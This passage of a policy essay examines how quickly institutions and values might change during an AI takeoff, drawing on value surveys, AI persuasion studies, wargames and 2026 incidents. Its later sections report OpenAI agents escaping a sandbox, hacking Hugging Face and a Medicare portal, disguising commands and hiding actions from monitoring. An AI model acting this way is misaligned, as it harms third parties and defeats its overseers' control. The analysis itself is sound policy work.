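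Visible danger helped overcome opposition to the bank rescue. On 29 September 2008 the House of Representatives rejected it, and the stock market had one of its worst days in decades. Four days later the House passed a revised version. The law also gave the Treasury broad powers, so when officials decided that buying shares in banks would work better than buying their bad mortgages, they didn't have to return to Congress.

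Governments also had agencies that could start work immediately. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve already dealt with banks every day, and American health agencies already knew how to fund trials and buy medicines. The US vaccine programme saved time by paying companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which risked public money rather than patients' safety.

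These advantages don't guarantee a fast response. In February 2020, America's main public health agency sent out faulty Covid tests, while federal rules kept many other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month. This happened even though the danger was visible, the agency was experienced, and testing faced little opposition. A list of famous successes also leaves out many emergencies in which governments were slow to decide.

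Agreement on the aim may be the hardest advantage to reproduce for AI. Nearly everyone wanted to win the war, keep the cash machines working and end the pandemic. When the aim was less clear, as with banking reform after 2008, governments took years. Some people want AI to advance as fast as possible and others want it to stop, and each side may see the same new system as evidence for its view.

The emergency measures were also mostly meant to protect or restore a familiar way of life. A government could prepare similarly for a specific AI danger, such as an attack on its power grid, by writing the plan and hiring the staff beforehand. It can't do this for a question such as who should own what AI produces, because there is no earlier arrangement to restore.

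### When the technology might speed up institutions

In all these cases, people did the reading, drafting and negotiating. AI could do some of that work, so future delays might be shorter. An official could use it to summarise thousands of consultation responses, or to find every older law that a new bill contradicts. But the EU AI Act also took time because Parliament and the member states disagreed about matters such as police use of facial recognition. If AI had saved a third of the 39 months, the Act would still have taken 26.

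Computers and email made it far quicker to write and circulate a bill, yet there is little sign that legislatures now pass major laws faster. This is a discouraging precedent for using AI to speed up lawmaking. Some of the saved effort goes into longer bills and more consultation. Lobbyists could also use AI to produce objections faster than officials could answer them.

The precedent might not hold, because word processors couldn't negotiate a compromise or judge whether a drug was safe. If AI could do both well, a regulator might decide in an afternoon what used to take a year, and historical averages would be a poor guide to its speed. But the regulator would be fast because people had left the decision to AI, and Kulveit and colleagues think people could gradually lose their influence this way.

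History is therefore more useful for identifying the causes of delay than for predicting how long a delay will last. AI might greatly shorten a delay caused by a shortage of inspectors, since it could do some of their work. It could do much less to shorten one caused by waiting to see how a treatment affects patients after ten years. It would not have sped up the change to the American email law, because the amendment was already written by 2016.

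## Panel surveys and experiments on how fast values change

Governments acted fastest in past emergencies when nearly everyone already agreed on the aim. On a new question, such as whether an AI may own property, people would first have to form a view. Sociologists have two rival accounts of how a society's views change. In one, people revise their beliefs throughout life as they encounter new information, neighbours and circumstances. In the other, people settle most of their views by early adulthood, and society's average view shifts mainly through cohort replacement, as older people die and younger people take their place.

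New circumstances might make people revise their beliefs faster, but cohort replacement runs at the pace of human lives, however fast AI advances.

### How replacement moves an average

Suppose a country has equal numbers of adults at every age from 20 to 79, approval of AI judges rises evenly from 20% among the oldest to 80% among the youngest, and nobody ever changes their mind. Average approval starts at 50%. Each year the oldest sixtieth of adults dies and an equally large group turns 20, 80% of whom approve. In the first year, approval is 60 points higher in the new group than in the group it replaces, which raises the average by one point. The average reaches 53% after three years, about 73% after thirty, and 80% after sixty.

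A 60-point difference between the oldest and youngest adults is unusually wide. With a 20-point difference, replacement would add only about one point in three years.

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart made the best-known case that deep values change this way. In surveys of six western European countries in 1970, people chose their two most important goals from a list of four: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. Inglehart called those who chose order and prices materialists, and those who chose the other two postmaterialists. Materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one overall, but the two groups were roughly equal among the youngest adults. He reasoned that people who grow up in peace and prosperity take security for granted and keep doing so as they age.

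Most of the young postmaterialists did not turn into materialists once they had mortgages and children. The gaps between generations stayed about the same over the next three decades, and by around 2000 the two types were about equally common in those countries. Answers also moved with inflation, as expected, since one of the four goals concerns prices. Over any three years, those swings could easily have hidden the generational trend.

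### Following the same people

Most opinion surveys question different people each time, so they can't show directly whether anyone has changed. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used panels from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same American adults three times over four years. It analysed 183 questions and scales from 2006 to 2014, covering subjects from abortion to how often people go to bars.

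Their method relies on a simple prediction. If people who change their answer have changed their mind for good, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If they have a settled view and merely waver around it, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. The equation is

expected *y*₃ = *α* + *β*[*φy*₂ + (1 − *φ*)*y*₁]

where *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ are a person's three answers and *β* describes how consistent the answers are. If *φ* is 0.5, views are settled. The closer it is to 1, the more the changes last.

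The data showed no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 items, about 40%. The other 108 showed some, but *φ* was between 0.5 and 0.6 on most items. One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If they had all been wavering, about half would have given the new answer again in the third interview. Instead, 147 did, 18 more than expected, and Kiley and Vaisey treat those 18 as the evidence of lasting change. The real number of lasting changes was probably nearer 37, still under 2% of the sample, since 37 people plus half of the remaining 220 makes 147.

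The method can miss a change that moves everybody in the same direction, because the constant *α* absorbs the shift and *φ* doesn't reflect it. This probably explains Kiley and Vaisey's odd finding that support for legalising marijuana grew mainly through cohort replacement. In Gallup's polls, support rose from 36% in 2005 to 51% in 2014. Replacement changes only about 15% of adults in nine years, so it could have produced that 15-point rise by itself only if everyone who died had opposed legalisation and everyone who came of age supported it. Many people must have changed their minds too. The method could also miss the effect of an AI system that nudged a whole population the same way, although ordinary repeated polls would detect the shift.

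Age made a difference for 22 of the 108 items, and in most of these, lasting changes were more common among younger people. For general political outlook and trust in other people, there was no evidence of lasting change after age 30. A short takeoff might therefore have a greater lasting effect on the values of people who were 20 at the time than on those of their parents.

Some attitudes changed much more readily. Confidence in the executive branch had the highest *φ*, at 0.95 in the panel that saw Barack Obama succeed George W. Bush, but only 0.57 in the panel that fell entirely within Obama's presidency. People were updating because the administration they were judging had changed. Trust in AI should likewise change faster than views on abortion or gender, because AI itself will be different next year. Changes in public behaviour, such as joining a church or switching party, also lasted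 better than private changes of opinion, probably because other people help sustain them.

Four years may be too short to capture every change in values. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from much longer panels that attitudes and values change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* still describes the field as having converged on low rates of lasting change in adulthood. Both findings can hold if most people go through few such transitions in any four years. If a takeoff eliminated the occupations of millions of people, they would all go through a major transition at about the same time, so rates measured in ordinary decades could underestimate how much their values would change.

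### Same-sex marriage

Support for same-sex marriage in the United States is the standard example of fast moral change. In Gallup's polls it rose from 27% in 1996 to 60% in 2015, the year the Supreme Court legalised such marriages nationwide. That averages about 1.7 points a year, or five points every three years. Support perhaps grew fastest from 2009 to 2012, when it rose from 40% to 50%.

Much of the growth in support for same-sex marriage came from people changing their minds. The sociologist Dawn Baunach estimated that changes within generations accounted for about two thirds of the shift between 1988 and 2006, and younger generations replacing older ones for the rest. In a 2013 Pew survey, 28% of supporters said they had once held a different view. Kiley and Vaisey also found lasting individual change on all six of their questions about gay rights. They link this to the issue's exceptional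 prominence and to public support from leading politicians, including Obama.

The case shows that adults can revise a moral view within years, but the conditions were favourable. Campaigners had argued for gay rights for decades before support rose quickly. Marriage was a familiar institution, and voters could ask gay relatives what they wanted from it. No voter knows a person who has been copied into a computer, and a debate about whether such copies may vote would have almost no earlier public argument to build on.

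### When a minority can change a convention

Averages can also hide sudden shifts. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a committed minority can overturn a group's habits once it is large enough. Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* describes ten groups of 20 people, each with a financial incentive to agree on a linguistic norm. Once a group had agreed, people working for the researchers began pushing an alternative and never gave in.

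These activists had no substantial effect when they made up 17%, 19% or 21% of their group, but at 25% they changed its behaviour rapidly, according to *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, a first-person account of the experiment in Atlas of Science. In *Scientific American*'s *The 25% Revolution*, Centola said that very little happens even at 24%, so campaigners close to success may give up because they can't tell how close they are. Observers would have the same difficulty, so a government that had seen no change in a social norm for two years couldn't conclude that the norm would stay the same for a third.

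The experiment is much weaker evidence about values. The participants had invented their convention minutes earlier and cared about it only because they were paid for agreeing. Centola and colleagues also assigned people at random to groups in which anyone could meet anyone, whereas real opponents of a change tend to live, work and worship with each other. People can switch to a new word without changing what they care about, as they do when they move abroad. The theory also predicts different thresholds in different settings, so the one-quarter threshold is not universal.

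It does suggest one way AI could speed up changes in convention. The activists' advantage was that they never wavered, and software can hold a position indefinitely. On an online forum with 300 human members, 100 AI accounts would make up a quarter of the participants. If the human members took these accounts for people, their sense of what is normal to say there might shift before many of them had changed their private opinions.

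### What remains of an opinion after ten months

AI can also change private opinions directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the three experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

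| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
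| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | About 16 hours of paid research in all | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They lost to the AI again even though, before their second attempt, they could practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

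The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took around a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of the claims were false.

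Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people re-rated the proposals they had discussed a median of ten months earlier. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. They had not preregistered this follow-up, but its result fits the panel surveys well. Most people had drifted back towards their original views, as the settled-views account predicts.

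Two measurements can't show how the effect faded. It might have declined steadily and still be falling toward zero, or most of it might have disappeared within a week and left a permanent shift of a couple of points. The difference matters because people talk to chatbots repeatedly. If each conversation left a lasting shift of two points, ten could move someone by twenty. Nobody has tested this yet, and later conversations would probably have less effect on people who already agreed.

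Some effects last better, at least for a while. In 2024 the psychologist Thomas Costello and his colleagues had an AI argue with people against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and showed no sign of recovering after two months. A specific factual rebuttal may be harder to forget than a general case for a policy, but two months is also a much shorter test than ten.

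Hackenburg and colleagues also measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1, neither effect was detectable.

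### Opinions and values

These experiments measured small acts of generosity and opinions about policies, both of which can change while a person's values stay the same. Suppose a voter supports a cap on rents because she cares about poor tenants. An AI gives her thirty claims about how caps reduce the supply of housing, and she turns against the cap but still cares about poor tenants. If she had come to care less about them, her views on evictions and housing benefit would probably have shifted too, and stayed that way after she learned that half the claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test for that kind of change in values.

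Their results are therefore weak evidence that AI can quickly change what people value, but much stronger evidence that it doesn't need to in order to sway a vote. A campaign to abolish the cap only needs voters to hold that opinion on polling day, so an effect that fades within ten months may be enough. AI could therefore influence a country's decisions during a takeoff even if its citizens' values hardly changed.

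### Writing and judging with AI

People can also absorb opinions from an AI that isn't openly arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. For one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for another, that it is bad.

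Participants could ignore the assistant's suggestions, but both their posts and their answers to a later survey shifted towards the view those suggestions favoured. A separate group of 500 judges independently rated the posts sentence by sentence. Jakesch and colleagues call this effect latent persuasion because nobody has to intend it. A model may be biased towards one view by accident and influence the people who use it to write emails.

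The researchers designed the experiment to find an effect if there was one. They used a strongly biased assistant, chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views, and ran the survey soon after the writing task. A shift measured on the same day is weak evidence of lasting change, since most of the AI's effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had disappeared ten months later.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that AI influences writers by directing their attention. A suggestion that appears just as a writer is looking for an idea highlights one way of framing the subject, and that framing affects which ideas seem natural to pursue next. Writers also rework the AI's text in their own tone and add their own experiences, so the result feels like theirs. The study wasn't designed to establish cause and effect, but if it is right, AI may mainly influence what people think about,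 much as newspapers make an issue seem important by covering it every day.

Working with a biased AI can shift even simple habits of judgment. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall. After some practice, participants had almost no bias. They then judged 300 sets while seeing the answers of an AI that was biased toward one answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and their own judgments became more biased. A doctor who reads hundreds of scans a week alongside a diagnostic AI could pick up its bias in much the same way, without anyone persuading her.

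### How technology changes morals

Most moral change that comes from technology happens without persuasion. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) lists six ways it happens. Technology can add options, make decisions easier or harder, make new relationships possible, change what people expect of each other within relationships, shift the balance of power between them, and change how they perceive a situation. The paper defines moral change as change in people's moral beliefs and behavior, whether or not those are morally right.

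The mobile phone is a small example of values changing within years, without anyone campaigning for the change. When telephones were fixed to a wall, nobody had to explain why they hadn't answered while out. Now people can almost always answer, so they are expected to apologise when they don't.

The mechanical ventilator could keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working. This preserved organs for donation and forced doctors to face the much harder question of whether such a patient was dead. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) adds to Danaher and Sætra's list by pointing out that the ventilator affected morality partly through a new concept, brain death. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel emphasises the uncertainty in such cases, when people no longer know what is right and have to work it out.

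Societies took decades to settle when a patient on a ventilator counts as dead. Ventilators spread through hospitals in the 1950s, a Harvard committee proposed its definition of brain death in 1968, and American lawyers drew up a uniform law in 1981. Japan didn't allow transplants from brain-dead donors on a regular legal basis until 1997. The technology was the same in both countries, so the difference must lie in how each society argued about brain death.

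Larger changes have taken longer still. In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022) examine four cases in which technology may have contributed to a moral revolution, though they deny that it was ever the sole cause. The most surprising case is duelling. Aristocrats had long defended their honour with duels, and moral arguments against the custom had achieved little. It died out in Britain by the mid-nineteenth century, partly because tradesmen and businessmen had taken it up, so it no longer marked rank. Hopster and colleagues propose that pistols helped spread duelling to the middle class. This is plausible because a pistol duel requires much less training than a sword fight, but they don't claim to have proved it to a historian's standard.

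Their fourth case, the plough, is from the distant past, but its moral consequences persist. The pork case concerns the possible future effects of artificial meat, which, as Stephen Downes notes in a summary of the paper, could make vegetarianism more palatable. People who no longer depend on pig farms may find it easier to admit that they disapprove of them.

In all these examples, morals changed once people began using the technology. Ventilators, for instance, raised moral questions for grieving families only after hospitals adopted them. If AI works the same way, changes in values will depend more on how widely it is used than on how capable it is. A system could then improve itself inside a company for two years without changing anyone's idea of right and wrong outside it. Chatbots are a partial exception because hundreds of millions of people already talk to them every week, so they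 could alter expectations of friendship, patience or privacy well before AI reorganises hospitals.

### Three years and thirty

One could infer from Goertzel's work that AI will be setting the direction before human psychology changes, and we can use the surveys to put rough numbers on this inference.

| What changes | In three years | In about thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adults who are new, in the replacement example | 5% | 50% |
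| Average approval, in the same example | Up 3 points | Up about 23 points |
| Support for same-sex marriage, if it kept up its average pace of 1996 to 2015 | Up about 5 points | Up about 52 points |

In a three-year takeoff, 95% of the adults at the end would have been adults at the beginning, and most would hold much the same moral views, so settled values would probably change little. Even if opinion moved as fast as it did on same-sex marriage, a view held by 30% of adults would reach only 35%. In a thirty-year soft takeoff, half the adults at the end would have grown up with AI of roughly human level or better, and a view that few people held at the start could gain a large majority.

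The inference is wrong about much else that people would call psychology. Trust in a particular AI, the habit of accepting its suggestions and the sense of what is normal to say could all change within a three-year takeoff, and some could change within an afternoon. These changes also affect who sets the direction. A minister who has learned to approve whatever the AI drafts has changed in an important way, even if she answers a values survey as she did before.

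A few points can also decide an election, so politics could change even if average values change slowly. The estimates come from decades in which most people kept their jobs, their institutions and their place as the most intelligent beings they knew of. Losing any of these could change adults' values faster than the panels suggest. But few of the factory workers displaced by the China shock in American towns moved into the new jobs around them, which is a reason not to count on faster change. Goertzel hopes people will pass into a new kind of humanity slowly enough to feel continuous with their old selves. In a three-year takeoff, most people would have to change their values far faster than these surveys have recorded.

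## Exercises and recent cases of institutions under time pressure

The surveys and histories come from periods when no AI could act on its own, so they can't show how a government would behave during a takeoff. Researchers have tried to find out by having people role-play one. Then in 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, and companies and officials had to respond for real.

### Acting out a takeoff

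The game Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as free-form role play, and its designers gave it formal rules in 2019. Teams race towards advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that there are usually four teams, representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, or about three in an abbreviated version.

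Facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years saw races destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them hold. These findings are plausible, but the rules start the players in a race, so the games can't show how likely a race is.

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project runs an exercise that can last more than six hours. One participant plays the AI and draws its goals from a set that includes aligned and misaligned ones. In one game, the organisers assumed that the American government would be much more alarmed and competent than most people expect. It led an agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In another, they made that assumption about China, which had much less leverage, and the AIs won easily. The results depended heavily on which government the organisers had assumed would be alarmed and competent.

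*AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a wargame adapted to focus on animal welfare, played in four rounds over three hours. The organisers matched roles to participants' expertise but called their own starting forecast amateurish.

Participants in RAND's exercises play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a cabinet-level group, and have to recommend a response to an AI emergency. According to Rich Girven of RAND, policymakers, researchers and industry leaders took part in 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. The runs lasted two hours each and totaled more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 people per run.

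*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four of these runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another scenario, in which a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. In two hours, participants can choose a response but can't find out whether it works.

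Most of the remedies proposed in these sessions would take much longer to put in place than the crisis would last. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes better biological surveillance and early warning, monitoring of proliferation, and more intelligence work. Its playbooks rely on these capabilities, so a government that hadn't built them beforehand couldn't follow the playbooks.

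Games are weak evidence about how people would behave in a real crisis. Players don't risk losing an election or a company, and a facilitator often has to decide within seconds whether a clever plan succeeds. Games also tend to skip the period before anyone knows there is a crisis. RAND's participants start with the principals already assembled, whereas in July 2026 OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents had attacked another company.

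### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's incident report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | 46 before |
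| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop | 14 before |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised server offline; cyber tests resume on 7 July | 6 before |
| 11 July | Agents start extracting data from Hugging Face's servers | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible | 5 after |
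| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and stops the test | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 after |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible | 14 after |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside reviewers publish reports | 46 after |
| 9 September | A US senator opens an inquiry | 60 after |
| 1 October | OpenAI's answers to the senator are due | 82 after |

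Hugging Face responded faster than OpenAI. With help from a Chinese open-weight model, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

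OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the connection between OpenAI's agents and the attack emerged only when OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials the agents had collected. Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

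OpenAI's response time depends on when one thinks it noticed the problem. It stopped the test one day after the alert of 19 July, 23 days after the alert of 27 June, and about eight weeks after a team first saw agents misusing the internet. OpenAI acted quickly once it understood that it had an emergency, but its staff had seen much of the evidence earlier without recognising what it meant. OpenAI says the managers responsible for incidents didn't know in early July how significant the agents' messages were, and that some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

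Like the governments that acted fast in past emergencies, OpenAI had done some of the work beforehand. Its products have an automatic system that reviews what agents do, but the company wasn't using it for its research. When OpenAI later ran the system on records of the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions.

The outside review couldn't establish how long OpenAI had known. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Three researchers spent six days at the company, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). They found that agents had disguised some commands in about 7% of the evaluated transcripts. METR called this small-scale, but later investigations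 would take longer if agents became better at disguising commands.

Senator Josh Hawley accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. OpenAI's own account supports the accusation for its on-call staff but doesn't show that senior executives knew. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that Hawley sent 16 detailed questions. By the time the answers were due, OpenAI had again stopped and restarted its most advanced training after a separate incident.

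### The Medicare breach

Australia's government took much longer to learn of a smaller break-in. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

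| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hasn't documented the breach | 19 June – 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI knows but hasn't told Australia | 12 August – 10 September | At least 29 days |
| OpenAI's email sits unread in a public inbox | 10 – 11 September | 1½ days |
| Officials investigate before the Prime Minister's office hears | 11 – 19 September | About 7½ days |
| The government prepares and announces its response, and parliament holds a hearing | 19 September – 6 October | 17 days |

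If Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had read the email at once and called the Prime Minister's office, it would have saved nine of the 109 days. OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 109. Officials couldn't respond to a breach they didn't know about. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach if the company hadn't sent its email.

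*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review old training and test runs. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, with OpenAI's models doing much of the reviewing. AI is speeding up the institution's response here, since no human team could read that much, but this also makes OpenAI dependent on AI to discover what its own models have done.

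Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts before speaking to anyone. He apologised and said the company had learned to inform people "even with partial information". It seems to have done so the week before the hearing, when, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, it alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. Kwon credited new real-time monitoring of models.

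Response time fell from at least 29 days to two, the clearest improvement in 2026, though this is based on the company's account of one incident. Australia launched a task force and a review of government computer systems. It also began considering a duty to report such breaches, and OpenAI said it would welcome one. Dedicated AI safety legislation may follow in 2027, but until then the next warning will probably depend on whether a developer chooses to send it.

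### Pausing and pacing

Besides fixing test environments, which doesn't slow AI down, some companies stopped parts of their work. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

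In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI spent the pause having teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October. It announced the restart three weeks later in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

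If an AI ability doubles every four months, it grows only about 6% in 11 days, so the pause gave the rest of society almost no extra time. OpenAI used it to find and close several ways out, but outsiders can't easily tell how well it did so. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

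In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators can tell the public how fast a company is moving if it lets them publish their findings, but they don't slow it down.

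Later that month, OpenAI made a more expensive decision and shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This shows that a leading company will sometimes give up a product for safety, although cancelling a release needn't slow research inside the company.

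Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction in February, when it removed a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. That makes the pledge weakest in a close race, when companies are most tempted to hurry. Amodei's call for coordination is at least consistent with the change, because a company that won't stop alone might still stop if its rivals did too.

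### Agreements between governments and companies

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's name for AI in general. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments, including internal controls, outside audits and reviews by company boards. Trump also set up a federal task force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

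The signatories didn't set dates for some of the main commitments until 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. If they meet these dates, the auditors will be in place about 25 weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. That would be extremely fast for regulation, but nobody can enforce the commitments.

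The United States and China also agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out the two governments' statements, which use different names for the talks but give them the same purpose. The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened about ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next meeting was due by November.

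Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings and share good methods of testing advanced models. Afterwards he said the two leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Leaders can easily make an unwritten promise within a few weeks because they don't have to settle how to check it.

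Neither agreement limits how fast anyone may develop AI. In Shenzhen, Trump said the technology needed watching but rejected "anything to control or stifle" it.

### Laws

Some American states already had incident-reporting laws in force or in preparation before the summer. California's, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. Both laws define incidents mainly by serious harm or the risk of it, so a break-in like the Medicare one might not count. If Australia had had a 72-hour rule that covered it, the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email would have shrunk to three. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because OpenAI had not yet discovered the break-in.

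Other states have added laws since. Connecticut's legislature held a hearing on a broad AI bill in March 2026, and by early May an industry group was asking the governor to veto it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that he signed it anyway. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill on safety protocols and incident reports but plans to bring it back.

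Congress has moved more slowly. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, a Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers audits and incident reporting for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements in these areas. In November its Democratic sponsor proposed letting stronger state laws stand.

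Fiefia objects to a provision in another proposed federal bill that would override state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Three years is also about the length of a semi-hard takeoff, so the override could outlast the period when state laws are most needed.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that even narrow attempts to regulate technology have repeatedly failed in Congress. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that OpenAI also called for regulation, with mandatory national requirements that include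 independent assessments.

The November elections may have changed the prospects for AI legislation. In an exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats won both chambers, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

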